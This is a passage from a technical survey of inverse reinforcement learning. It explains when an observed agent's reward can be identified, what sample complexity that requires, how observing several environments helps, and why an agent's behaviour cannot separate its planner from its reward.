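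The two-state environment from the previous section illustrates the gap between the two sets. Suppose the recordings show an agent that always moves from A and always stays in B. The destination reward, under which the agent gives up reward in A to reach B, fits this behavior if the untried action, staying in A, keeps the agent in A. If that action also led to B, the agent could take the higher reward and still reach B, so the destination reward would not fit. The destination reward therefore belongs to the outer set but not the inner one.

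When the only data come from an agent that never randomizes, Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in the inner set gives the agent's own action at least as much reward as any alternative, in every state the agent visits. An observer who insists on certainty can therefore never conclude that the agent is giving something up now for a later benefit, which rules out most explanations that involve planning. Some of these explanations become possible again once the observer learns where one unused action leads, provided it leads somewhere different from the agent's own action.

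When the environment is random, the recordings must also include the rare states that the agent visits. To have a 95% chance of seeing a state that occurs in one run in a thousand, an observer needs about 3,000 runs. One sighting is enough to learn what a deterministic agent does in that state, so the number of runs needed to learn its policy depends on how rare the states are, not on how accurately the observer wants to infer the rewards.

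### The cost of locating the feasible set

Metelli and colleagues calculate how much data an observer needs under much better conditions. Their observer already knows the agent's policy and can try any action in any state at any time step, as often as necessary, to see a random next state. The agent acts for H steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The estimated feasible set is accurate to within ε if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε everywhere, and vice versa. The observer may fail to reach this accuracy with probability at most δ. In the hardest environments, the number of samples required is at least of order

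H³nk/ε² × (log(1/δ) + n),

where n and k are the numbers of states and actions, as before.

In this expression, halving ε takes four times as many samples, as it does when estimating any average. Each of the nk pairs of state and action needs its own samples. An error in a transition probability can affect the rewards of up to H remaining steps, which multiplies the number of samples by H². The third factor of H appears because the transition probabilities may change from step to step. If they stay the same, H² replaces H³. Greater confidence takes few extra samples, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

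The second n comes from the number of states an action can lead to. In the hard case that Metelli and colleagues construct, the agent's usual action leads to many next states with equal probability. Another action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. A reward for reaching the more likely half would make this action better than the usual one, so telling whether such a reward fits the agent's behavior requires knowing which states are in that half. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with n, so the information needed to find the right one grows in proportion to n.

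With their constants, an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 12 steps requires at least 1.5 million samples for an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 1/32. An environment with ten yes/no variables requires 143 million, and one with twenty requires about 150 trillion. Each new variable doubles the number of states and so roughly quadruples the data needed. The data needed grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

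A simple method comes close to this minimum. The observer samples every state, action and step equally often, and stops when the margins of error are small enough. Metelli and colleagues prove that this takes the same number of samples as the lower bound, up to constants and logarithmic factors, so a cleverer sampling plan can't help much in the worst case. They leave open how much less data an easier environment would need.

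### Finding one reward that fits

The bound is much smaller if one suitable reward is enough. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who knows the policy and wants any reward function that generates it. There are two actions, rewards are discounted and depend only on the state, and the observer must estimate the transition probabilities from a recorded sequence of transitions. They construct n environments that are hard to tell apart, each with a reward that generates the policy in that environment but not in the others. An observer with too few transitions picks the wrong environment at least half the time, and the number of transitions needed to avoid this grows as n log n.

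For 100 states, Komanduru and Honorio's formula gives a minimum of 47 transitions, while the minimum for a different task, estimating the whole feasible set, is 1.5 million samples. The n log n rate also depends on a construction in which the best action's advantage over the others shrinks as the number of states n grows, roughly in proportion to n^(−3/2). In simulations with five and seven states, every method Komanduru and Honorio tried succeeded less than half the time when the amount of data was near or below their bound.

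Finding a reward that fits an agent's behavior would be trivial if rewards could depend on actions. As Lazzati and colleagues point out, a reward of 0 for whatever the agent does and −1 for everything else always fits. Finding this reward takes no data about the environment, but the reward doesn't explain why the agent acts as it does.

Restricting rewards to states can also make the feasible set unstable. In an example from Metelli and colleagues, the agent's action leads to room X with probability 51% and to room Y with probability 49%, while the alternative leads to each with probability 50%. The agent's choice implies that Y is no better than X, but an observer who estimates 49% for X instead of 51% would conclude that X is no better than Y. However small the error, the closest reward in the estimated set can differ from the true one by half of the allowed range. If rewards may also depend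 on the action, adding a tiny bonus for the chosen action makes the true reward consistent with the estimated probabilities, so small errors have small effects. Restricting rewards to states can therefore make a strictly optimal agent's reward harder to estimate, even though it can make a soft-optimal agent's reward identifiable up to a constant.

### Large state spaces

An observer can't sample every state when there are trillions of them. A common remedy is to describe each pair of state and action by d known features and assume that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. The observer can then use data from one state to learn about others, and d may be small even when the number of states is infinite.

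This solves only half of the problem. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that if the observer already knows the agent's policy, the number of exploratory runs needed to estimate the feasible set depends on d, not n. If the observer must also learn the policy, the number of observations of the agent must grow at least in proportion to n, even if the agent never randomizes and the observer can ask what it would do in any state.

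A case with one feature suggests why. Suppose the reward is an unknown weight times the feature, and each state offers a choice between a high and a low value of it. In 999 of 1,000 states the agent picks the high value, which fits any weight of zero or more. If it picks the low value in the remaining state, only a weight of zero fits. Any of the thousand states could be the exception, so the observer may have to check all of them to know the feasible set.

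### Scoring one reward at a time

The feasible set is fragile in this way because membership is all or nothing. Lazzati and colleagues propose giving each candidate reward a score instead. The score of a reward r is

C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected total that any policy can earn under r, and J_E(r) is the expected total that the agent's own policy earns. A score of zero means that r is in the feasible set. A small positive score means that the agent would be doing almost as well as possible if r were its goal. They call this *reward compatibility*, although a higher score means a worse fit.

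In one example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The first row lists her true rewards.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Cake slightly ahead | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Soup lover | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cake hater | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards alike, although the second is nearly right. The score separates it from the soup lover's.

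Scores also take much less data to estimate. The observer estimates J_E(r) by averaging the total reward that r assigns to each recorded run, which doesn't require knowing what the agent does in every state. The observer estimates J*(r) by exploring the environment and computing the best policy for r. With linear features, the required numbers of recorded and exploratory runs depend on d, H, ε and δ but not on n. If the observer accepts every reward with an estimated score of at most ε, then with high probability the accepted rewards include the whole feasible set and none with a true score above 2ε.

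Without linear features, an observer who wants to be able to score every possible reward needs an amount of exploration that has the same form as the bound of Metelli and colleagues, including the factor (log(1/δ) + n). For a few candidate rewards chosen in advance, the n in that factor disappears, because the observer only needs to know how the environment affects those rewards and doesn't have to guard against every way of splitting up the next states.

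The later paper *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) extends the method to agents that make mistakes. If the observer knows that the agent falls short of the best possible total by an amount between L and U, the rewards that fit the behavior are those with scores in that range. When L is above zero, this rules out every reward under which the behavior would be perfect. The paper also adapts the score to cases where the observer has only recordings and can't explore further. The amount of data needed again depends on the rarest combination of state and action in the recordings. Combining such recordings with linear features remains an open problem.

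The last row of the table shows that a score can't supply information that the behavior lacks. The cake hater's reward is badly wrong about the cake and the soup, but it has the same score as the nearly right reward because the person only eats the muffin. To tell these two rewards apart, the observer would have to take the muffin off the menu.

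## What observation in other environments adds

A menu without the muffin is a second environment. The person's choice from it narrows the feasible set only if her reward function is the same for both menus, and nearly all the results below assume this.

### Two policies, one reward function

Suppose two soft-optimal agents share a reward function but face different transition probabilities, T₁ and T₂, or different discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. Each policy alone leaves n numbers free: the values v₁(s) for the first agent and v₂(s) for the second. But the formula for the feasible rewards must now give the same answer for both agents:

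λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_s′ T₁(s′|s, a) v₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_s′ T₂(s′|s, a) v₂(s′).

This holds for every state and action, which gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Even with two actions, there are as many equations as unknowns.

Cao and colleagues proved that two policies determine the reward up to a constant when the environments differ enough in their effect on values, but they didn't check this condition in their experiments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a computer can run. The coefficients of the unknowns form a matrix M with 2n columns and, for each action a, the n rows

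[ I − γ₁T₁,ₐ  −(I − γ₂T₂,ₐ) ].

The rank of M is the number of independent equations. It is always less than 2n, because adding c/(1 − γ₁) to every v₁ and c/(1 − γ₂) to every v₂ leaves all the equations true. This change adds c to every reward, which doesn't affect behavior. Any other change that leaves the equations true changes some rewards more than others. The two policies therefore identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of M is 2n − 1, or 2|S| − 1 in the notation of Rolland and colleagues.

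When the rank is lower, 2n − rank(M) free dimensions remain. If the two environments are identical, the rank is n, so all n free dimensions remain and the second policy adds no information.

### Two discount factors

The condition becomes simpler when the agents face the same transition probabilities and differ only in patience. Suppose changes d₁ and d₂ to the two sets of values leave all the equations true. Then for every state and action,

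d₁(s) − d₂(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) (γ₁d₁(s′) − γ₂d₂(s′)).

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the function γ₁d₁ − γ₂d₂ must have the same expected next value whatever the agent does. If only constant functions have this property, d₁ and d₂ must be constant, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant. In matrix form, this condition means that subtracting one action's transition matrix from each of the others and stacking the differences vertically gives a matrix of rank n − 1. Rolland and colleagues point out that this is also the condition under which a single environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state.

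The two-state example meets the condition. Staying and moving lead to different states, so a function has the same value at the next state under both actions only if it is equal in A and B. Behavior at a second discount factor must therefore distinguish the journey reward from the destination reward, which produce identical policies at 0.9. At 0.5, an agent with the journey reward still moves from A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time. With the destination reward, both figures fall to 64%.

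The observer can also work backward from the frequencies. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gaps v(B) − v(A) at the two discount factors. Comparing the two actions within a state, and then comparing staying in A with staying in B, gives

0.9g₁ − 0.5g₂ = 0.8 and 0.1g₁ − 0.5g₂ = −0.8

if the second agent's figures are 64%. The only solution is g₁ = g₂ = 2, which is the destination reward. If the second agent's figures are 80%, both right-hand sides are zero and so are both gaps, which is the journey reward.

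Any two different discount factors satisfy the condition here, but nearly equal ones help little in practice. At 0.89, the agent with the destination reward moves from A 79.7% of the time, and distinguishing that from 80% takes about 60,000 visits to A. At 0.5, a few dozen visits are enough. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how strongly the equations magnify errors. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for transition probabilities that the observer has estimated. It uses the second smallest singular value of the estimated M, which measures how close M is to losing rank. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the rank condition holds whenever this singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor.

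### Random environments and a grid

Rolland and colleagues first tested their condition on randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. The condition requires a matrix of rank 35, and the matrix had that rank for all 100 random seeds. This is unsurprising, because random numbers almost never produce the coincidences that lower a matrix's rank.

Their second test used a grid of 100 cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right but sometimes slips to a random neighboring cell. The reward combined a value for each cell with a penalty for the direction of movement, which was lowest for up (0) and highest for right (30). Policies from two grids, with slip probabilities of 20% and 40%, were enough to recover all 400 rewards up to a constant. Policies for two discount factors in a single grid worked equally well. In both cases, the second policy cut the number of free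 dimensions from 100 to 1.

### Variables the agent can't influence

No number of environments can do this if the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather. If an agent can't affect the rain, a reward for rain adds the same expected total to all of its plans. A wetter climate or a more patient agent changes that total, but it is still the same for every plan. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can add a separate constant to the rewards for each value of an exogenous variable and still match the behavior seen in any set of environments. The variable may affect everything else in the environment, as long as nothing else affects it.

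With several exogenous variables, the observer can add a separate constant for each combination of their values. The table starts with ten yes/no variables that the agent can influence and then adds exogenous ones.

| Exogenous yes/no variables | Free dimensions after one environment | Minimum after any number of environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 32 |
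| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Other environments can remove the exponential growth that comes from variables under the agent's influence, but the growth from exogenous variables remains.

These free dimensions are harmless as long as the agent cannot affect the variable. But an agent that likes rain and one that hates it will act differently once they can choose between living in a wet city and a dry one. To learn how an agent values something, an observer therefore needs to see it act in an environment where it has some control over that thing.

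### Predicting behavior in a third environment

Many observers want to know what an agent would do somewhere new, which can be easier than identifying its reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits two observed policies also gives the correct policy in a third environment. Their answer is that this happens exactly when watching an agent in the third environment would remove no more free dimensions. If M₃ is the matrix of coefficients for all three environments, the condition is

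2n − rank(M) = 3n − rank(M₃).

If the condition fails, at least one reward fits both observed policies and gives the wrong policy in the third environment.

Rolland and colleagues tested how much observing policies in several environments narrows down the reward. They used a windy grid with 400 states (100 cells times four wind directions). The wind pushes the agent but the agent can't affect the wind, so the reward isn't identifiable. Adding policies from grids with different wind distributions reduced the number of free dimensions in the reward up to the fourth policy, and further policies removed none. The rewards that fit those four policies also gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four policies were enough because there are four wind directions. This is plausible, since any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination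 of four independent ones.

Their other example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and a productivity shock that the firm can't influence. With 20 values for each, there are 400 states, so identification requires a rank of 799. Two environments that differed only in the volatility of the shock gave a rank of 552, which leaves 248 free dimensions.

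The exogenous shock explains only 20 of these. Another 19 arise because capital follows the same rule in both environments, so potential shaping that depends only on capital leaves both policies unchanged. These dimensions don't affect predictions about a third environment with a different volatility, since capital follows the same rule there too. Rolland and colleagues found that their condition held for such an environment with a volatility of 0.6, even though the first two had volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04.

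Predictions for a new discount factor can be less reliable. In a three-state example from Rolland and colleagues, observing agents with two different discount factors leaves two free dimensions in the reward, and observing an agent with a third removes one of them. Some rewards that fit the first two agents therefore give wrong predictions for the third. Rolland and colleagues prove that this can't happen if some action commutes with all the others, meaning that swapping the order of that action and any other doesn't change where the agent is likely to end up.

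The choice of environment can also matter more than the number of environments. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Behavior in the first grid rules out every reward that behavior in the second rules out, plus some others, so an observer who can see only one grid should choose the first.

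### Known features

Exogenous variables no longer prevent identification if the observer knows which features the reward depends on and no combination of those features gives a reward that depends only on the exogenous variable. Rolland and colleagues add the d feature weights to the unknowns, for a total of 2n + d. If some combination of features gives a constant reward, the rank must be 2n + d − 1, and the observer can identify the reward up to a constant. Otherwise the rank must be 2n + d, and the observer can recover the reward exactly.

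In the investment model, the firm's true reward is its output plus its capital after depreciation minus its investment. With these three quantities as features, the rank is 803, or 2 × 400 + 3, so the weights of 1, 1 and −1 are identifiable.

This result looks fragile. In the model's equations, before rounding to 20 values, next period's capital is the sum of the second and third features. Those two features can therefore express a bonus for the firm's current capital and a discounted penalty for next period's capital. This is potential shaping, and it cancels in both environments if they share a discount factor. Rounding makes the cancellation inexact, which may be the only reason the rank is high enough. Observing firms with different discount factors would be a safer way to identify the weights.

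### Deadlines and changing rewards

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future steps to consider, so the same reward produces a different policy at each step. If the final state has no value, only immediate rewards count on the last step, which separates the journey reward from the destination reward as a discount factor of 0 would.

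Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which the policy of an agent with a deadline identifies its reward up to a constant, if that reward stays the same at every step. The agent must be able to reach every state, and its actions must differ enough in how much time they lead it to spend in each state. If the environment isn't random, the agent can stay where it starts, and every other state is at most m steps away, then a deadline of m + 1 steps is long enough.

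If the reward may change at every step, a deadline adds free dimensions instead, as an earlier section explained. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) consider rewards that change only occasionally, and look for the reward sequence that fits the policy with the fewest switches. Their algorithm works backward from the deadline, extending each stretch for as long as a single reward function can explain the agent's choices in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the minimum number of switches in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

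The paper also covers rewards that combine a few features unknown to the observer. Finding the smallest number of features that fits amounts to minimizing the rank of a matrix. Solving this exactly is hard, so the paper uses a standard approximation.

Both methods rely on a preference for simple explanations. A reward that switches at every step can fit the same policy as a reward that switches once, so the observer needs some other reason to believe the agent's goals are stable.

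### Rewards that depend on the outcome

The rank conditions apply to rewards that depend only on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the action's outcome, its average for a given state and action changes with the transition probabilities, so the two sides of the first equation in this section may differ.

Skalse and Abate prove that however slightly two environments differ in their transition probabilities, some rewards that fit the policy in the first give the wrong optimal policies in the second. Their measure of the distance between rewards runs from 0 to 1 and bounds the worst-case loss. When the observer applies the rewards that fit the policy in the second environment, some of them are always at distance 1 from each other, the maximum.

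They illustrate this with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, straight or diagonal, while another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Suppose also that each gives the same rewards with the opposite sign for steps to the left. Both then average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left, and 0 for up or down, so they produce the same policy. On a grid without slipping, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

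A change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go to its goal directly or through a stopover. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can add 900 to the reward for reaching the stopover and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step, because the later loss is discounted to 900 and cancels the gain. At a discount factor of 0.89, the loss is discounted to 890, so the route through the stopover gains 10, which may be more than all the other rewards combined.

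These worst cases depend on rewards that can be arbitrarily large compared with the differences that drive the agent's choices. If the observer can cap the rewards, a small change in the transition probabilities can change the average reward for an action only slightly. The theorems also concern data from a single environment.

Observing behavior in more environments helps identify a transition reward, but far more slowly than it does a reward on states and actions. For rewards on states and actions, two environments can be enough, whatever their size. With 100 states and 4 actions, a transition reward has 40,000 dimensions, and each policy can fix at most 300 of them. Potential shaping accounts for 100 dimensions that no number of environments can fix if the discount factor stays the same, because shaping that depends on the outcome cancels under any transition probabilities. Fixing the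 other 39,900 takes at least 133 environments. With ten yes/no variables and four actions, the minimum is 1,365, and each additional variable roughly doubles it.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter may be able to design the environments instead of taking them as given. Amin and Singh study a strictly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They separate two reasons why an observer can't identify the reward. The *representational* reason is that no behavior can reveal the reward's units or zero point, or rule out a constant reward. The *experimental* reason is that the environments tried so far don't distinguish between two rewards that would produce different behavior in other environments. An experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities can eliminate the experimental ambiguity to any desired accuracy.

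The method begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. All the pairs can be tested at once in a single environment, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. From every other state, the agent then chooses between staying forever and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. The experimenter raises α if the agent takes the gamble and lowers it if the agent stays. Repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the α at which the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state's reward lies between the worst and the best.

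Ten yes/no variables give 1,024 states. Finding the best state takes 10 environments, finding the worst takes another 10, and estimating every other state's reward to within a thousandth of the range takes 10 more, for a total of 30. With 20 variables, or about a million states, the total is 50, so each additional variable adds only two environments. But the experimenter must still observe a choice in every state of every environment, and the number of states doubles with each variable.

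Few experimenters can make any state lead to any other, so Amin and Singh also consider a limited set of environments, such as mazes in which the experimenter can only add or remove walls. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a cell x, and that path passes through a cell y. The agent may also value y, but the observer can't tell until a new wall forces the agent to choose between the two. Among the available environments, their algorithm picks the one that would remove the most volume from the feasible set even if the agent responded in the least informative way. The algorithm removes nearly as much volume as the best possible plan, but uses more environments by a logarithmic factor.

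A test of the method used mazes of 100 cells, with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. For comparison, the test included many ways of choosing a reward from behavior in a single maze, and even the best misjudged the value of at least one cell by more than 5.

A smaller volume doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, however, because the remaining rewards may still differ in the environment where the observer will use them.

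### Tasks the observer doesn't choose

An assistant usually must handle whatever tasks come up. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) model this by splitting a person's reward in each task into a known part, such as points for parking a car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers.

If the assistant can set the known part of the reward, it can learn the unknown part quickly. In each state, the person either stays or goes to a reference state worth 0, and the assistant adjusts the known reward for staying until the person is nearly indifferent between the two. Each task can test all the states at once, so ten tasks locate every unknown reward to within a thousandth, however many states there are. The known rewards also provide units for measuring the unknown ones, and behavior alone can't reveal those units.

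An assistant that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward, but it may not need to. If it faces the same task every day, for example, it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count the assistant's mistakes. The assistant proposes a policy for each task, and the proposal is a mistake if it would lose more than ε. Only then does the person demonstrate the right policy.

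Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains all the unknown rewards still under consideration, and it acts as if the center were correct. Every mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the algorithm then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the remaining half. With d unknown numbers, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). The volume can't shrink forever, because the algorithm never rules out rewards very close to the true one. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

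2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

no matter how many tasks arise or in what order. For ten features and an ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes. If every combination of ten yes/no variables has its own unknown reward, it is about 15 million. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep the worst-case number of mistakes below the order of d log(1/ε), so with separate rewards for each state, the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

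Setting the known rewards in a fixed environment doesn't solve the problem of exogenous variables. Amin and colleagues show that if every policy gives the same total for some combination of states, such as all the rainy ones, the assistant may never learn the person's reward for that combination. Not knowing this reward never causes the assistant to make a mistake in that environment.

### Other agents as the environment

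When several agents interact, each is part of the others' environment, so an observer who is one of them can change the others' environment by acting differently. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a leader who commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. Its main example is a ranger who plans patrols and a poacher who chooses where to hunt.

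Suppose the ranger divides patrols equally between the north and the south. One poacher earns 2 at a site without a patrol and 0 at a site with one. Another earns 1 wherever the ranger is. Both average 1 at each site, so each hunts equally often in the north and the south, and we can't tell them apart however much data we collect from these patrols. If the ranger always patrols the north, the first poacher hunts mostly in the south, while the second still hunts equally often in both places.

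Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, a leader who learns from the follower's responses to only one policy can't guarantee a loss below a certain level, even with unlimited data. They also give an algorithm that chooses the leader's policies based on what the follower's responses will reveal. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the loss after K rounds is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the guaranteed loss. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

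## When the agent's planning or options are unknown

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into choices, but with people the observer has to guess. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Two observers may disagree about this student's goals solely because they hold different beliefs about how the student plans. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take will conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. One who thinks that people overvalue immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

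### Any reward fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, work out what an observer can infer without assuming anything about how the agent plans. They define a *planner* as any process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner–reward pair fits an agent if its planner turns its reward function into the agent's policy.

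For any observed policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy given that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

A small example shows how little behavior reveals about an agent's reward when its planning is unknown. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and the reward is either R or −R. There are four policies that pick one action in each state. A planner assigns one policy to R and one to −R, so there are 4² = 16 planners. Four of them give the observed policy when the reward is R, and four when it is −R. The observation rules out 24 of the 32 planner–reward pairs, but if all planners were equally likely beforehand, R and −R remain equally likely. With n states and k actions, the share of pairs that remain possible is k⁻ⁿ for either reward. Adding states or actions therefore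 rules out a larger share of the pairs without revealing anything more about the reward.

Most of these planners are absurd, but one of the troublesome ones simply looks for the lowest total reward instead of the highest. The robot from the first section earns 1 for each step it stays in the hall, so it goes there and stays. Suppose instead that it loses 1 for each step in the hall and uses this planner. Staying in the hall forever gives −10, the lowest possible total, so this robot also leaves the dock and stays in the hall. If an assistant helping the first robot inferred the penalty and maximized reward on that basis, it would keep the robot out of the hall, and the robot would earn 0 under its true reward instead of 10.

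Minimizing −R is the same as maximizing R in every environment and under every discount factor. Observing the agent in other environments therefore can't separate these two explanations, although it can reduce n free dimensions to one when the choice rule is known. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a third kind of ambiguity, in addition to the representational and experimental kinds that Amin and Singh distinguish.

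A cautious policy doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result of Tom Everitt and colleagues. The proof is short when the negative of every possible reward function is also possible. Among the possible reward functions, one has the largest difference, D, between the total rewards of its best and worst policies. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its losses under this reward function and its negative add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. If the robot's rewards can range from −1 to 1, D is 20, and no policy can guarantee a loss below 10.

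### Preferring the simplest pair

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. To apply it, Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a planner–reward pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.

Suppose that the simplest pair that fits a person's behavior takes a program of 1,000,000 bits. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward turns this into a program that prints the person's policy. If the instruction takes 50 bits, the policy's complexity is at most 1,000,050 bits. A few more instructions, say another 50 bits, can then turn the program for the policy into a program for any of these pairs:

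- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else

All three pairs fit the behavior, and none takes more than 1,000,100 bits, so they are within 100 bits of the simplest pair. They are also useless to an assistant, because the zero reward gives it no reason to do anything and the reward for following the policy would lead it to help the person repeat every mistake.

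The same reasoning applies to the true pair of planner and reward, whatever it is. A short instruction is enough to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner treat every reward as its negative. The resulting pair fits the same behavior and has nearly the same complexity, but pursuing its reward would mean doing the opposite of what the person wants.

All of this depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages. Occam's razor would select the true pair in a language that prints it with a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner or reversing both signs add at most a small number of bits, c.

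How small c must be depends on how the observer uses complexity. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. A pair that is simpler by 50 bits, a tiny difference next to a million, would then have a prior probability about 10¹⁵ times as high. So the three useless pairs could still be far less probable than the true pair if the true pair were the simplest. The reversed pair is harder to rule out, because in most programming languages it takes as many characters to search for a minimum as for a maximum. An observer could pick a language in which minimizers take longer to describe, but that would amount to assuming that people aren't minimizers.

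Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the useless ones. In one of their examples, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains these facts, but the true pair must also specify which of them count as mistakes, and people disagree about this. Judgments of rationality vary between cultures, and some participants in an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

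This shows that the true pair contains information that the policy doesn't, but not that the pair takes a longer program. The shortest way to generate a person's behavior might be to simulate something like a planner pursuing something like a reward. A similar argument seems to apply to physics, where a "law" that lists every event is hardly longer than the shortest description of those events. But physicists mainly want predictions, and for predicting a person's behavior the choice of pair doesn't matter, because all the pairs that fit the person's whole policy predict the same behavior. Only someone who wants to help the person, or to correct their mistakes, needs to know which part of the program is the reward.

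Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalizing slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three useless pairs. But an observer could still divide the states into two groups and put the policy into the planner for one group and into the reward for the other.

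### What an observer can assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as rational or which rewards are plausible, and that no observation of behavior can supply them. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they presumably share many such assumptions.

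One assumption is not enough to identify what a person wants. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want excludes the minimizer, but not the reward for following the policy, because a person with that reward would be perfectly rational. Requiring the reward to depend only on states would usually exclude that reward, but would still allow a reward of zero everywhere.

The observer can also assume too little about how well the agent plans. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning what to do. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss shrinks to zero over time, then in general the agent's behavior reveals only which action it prefers in each state. To estimate the rewards themselves, the observer must also know something about how often the agent takes worse actions, which a Boltzmann-type rule specifies.

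The choices of a person with a known bias can reveal more about their goals than the choices of a perfectly rational person. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole, and there is a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The observer has to know that the person is an optimist, though, and Skalse and Abate argue that we will never have an error-free model of human behavior, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

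Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, calls a bet from Bob, who is acting confidently. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a program, we could see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But we would first need to know which of her variables represent the cards and which represent Bob, and identifying the equivalents in a human brain is also hard.

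### Learning the planner from known rewards

An observer who sometimes knows what a person is trying to do can use those cases to study how the person plans. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents in 14 × 14 mazes, where seven cells had rewards or penalties. The 12 types of agent included ones that were optimal, shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or tempted by nearby rewards, along with a noisy version of each.

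For each type of agent, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, using 7,000 mazes with known rewards. They then used the trained network to infer the rewards in 1,000 other mazes, adjusting the rewards until the network's policy matched the agent's.

A second method used no known rewards. It first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the agent's behavior. This method assumes that the agent is close to optimal. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

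| How the observer models the planner | Average over 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy version of the optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
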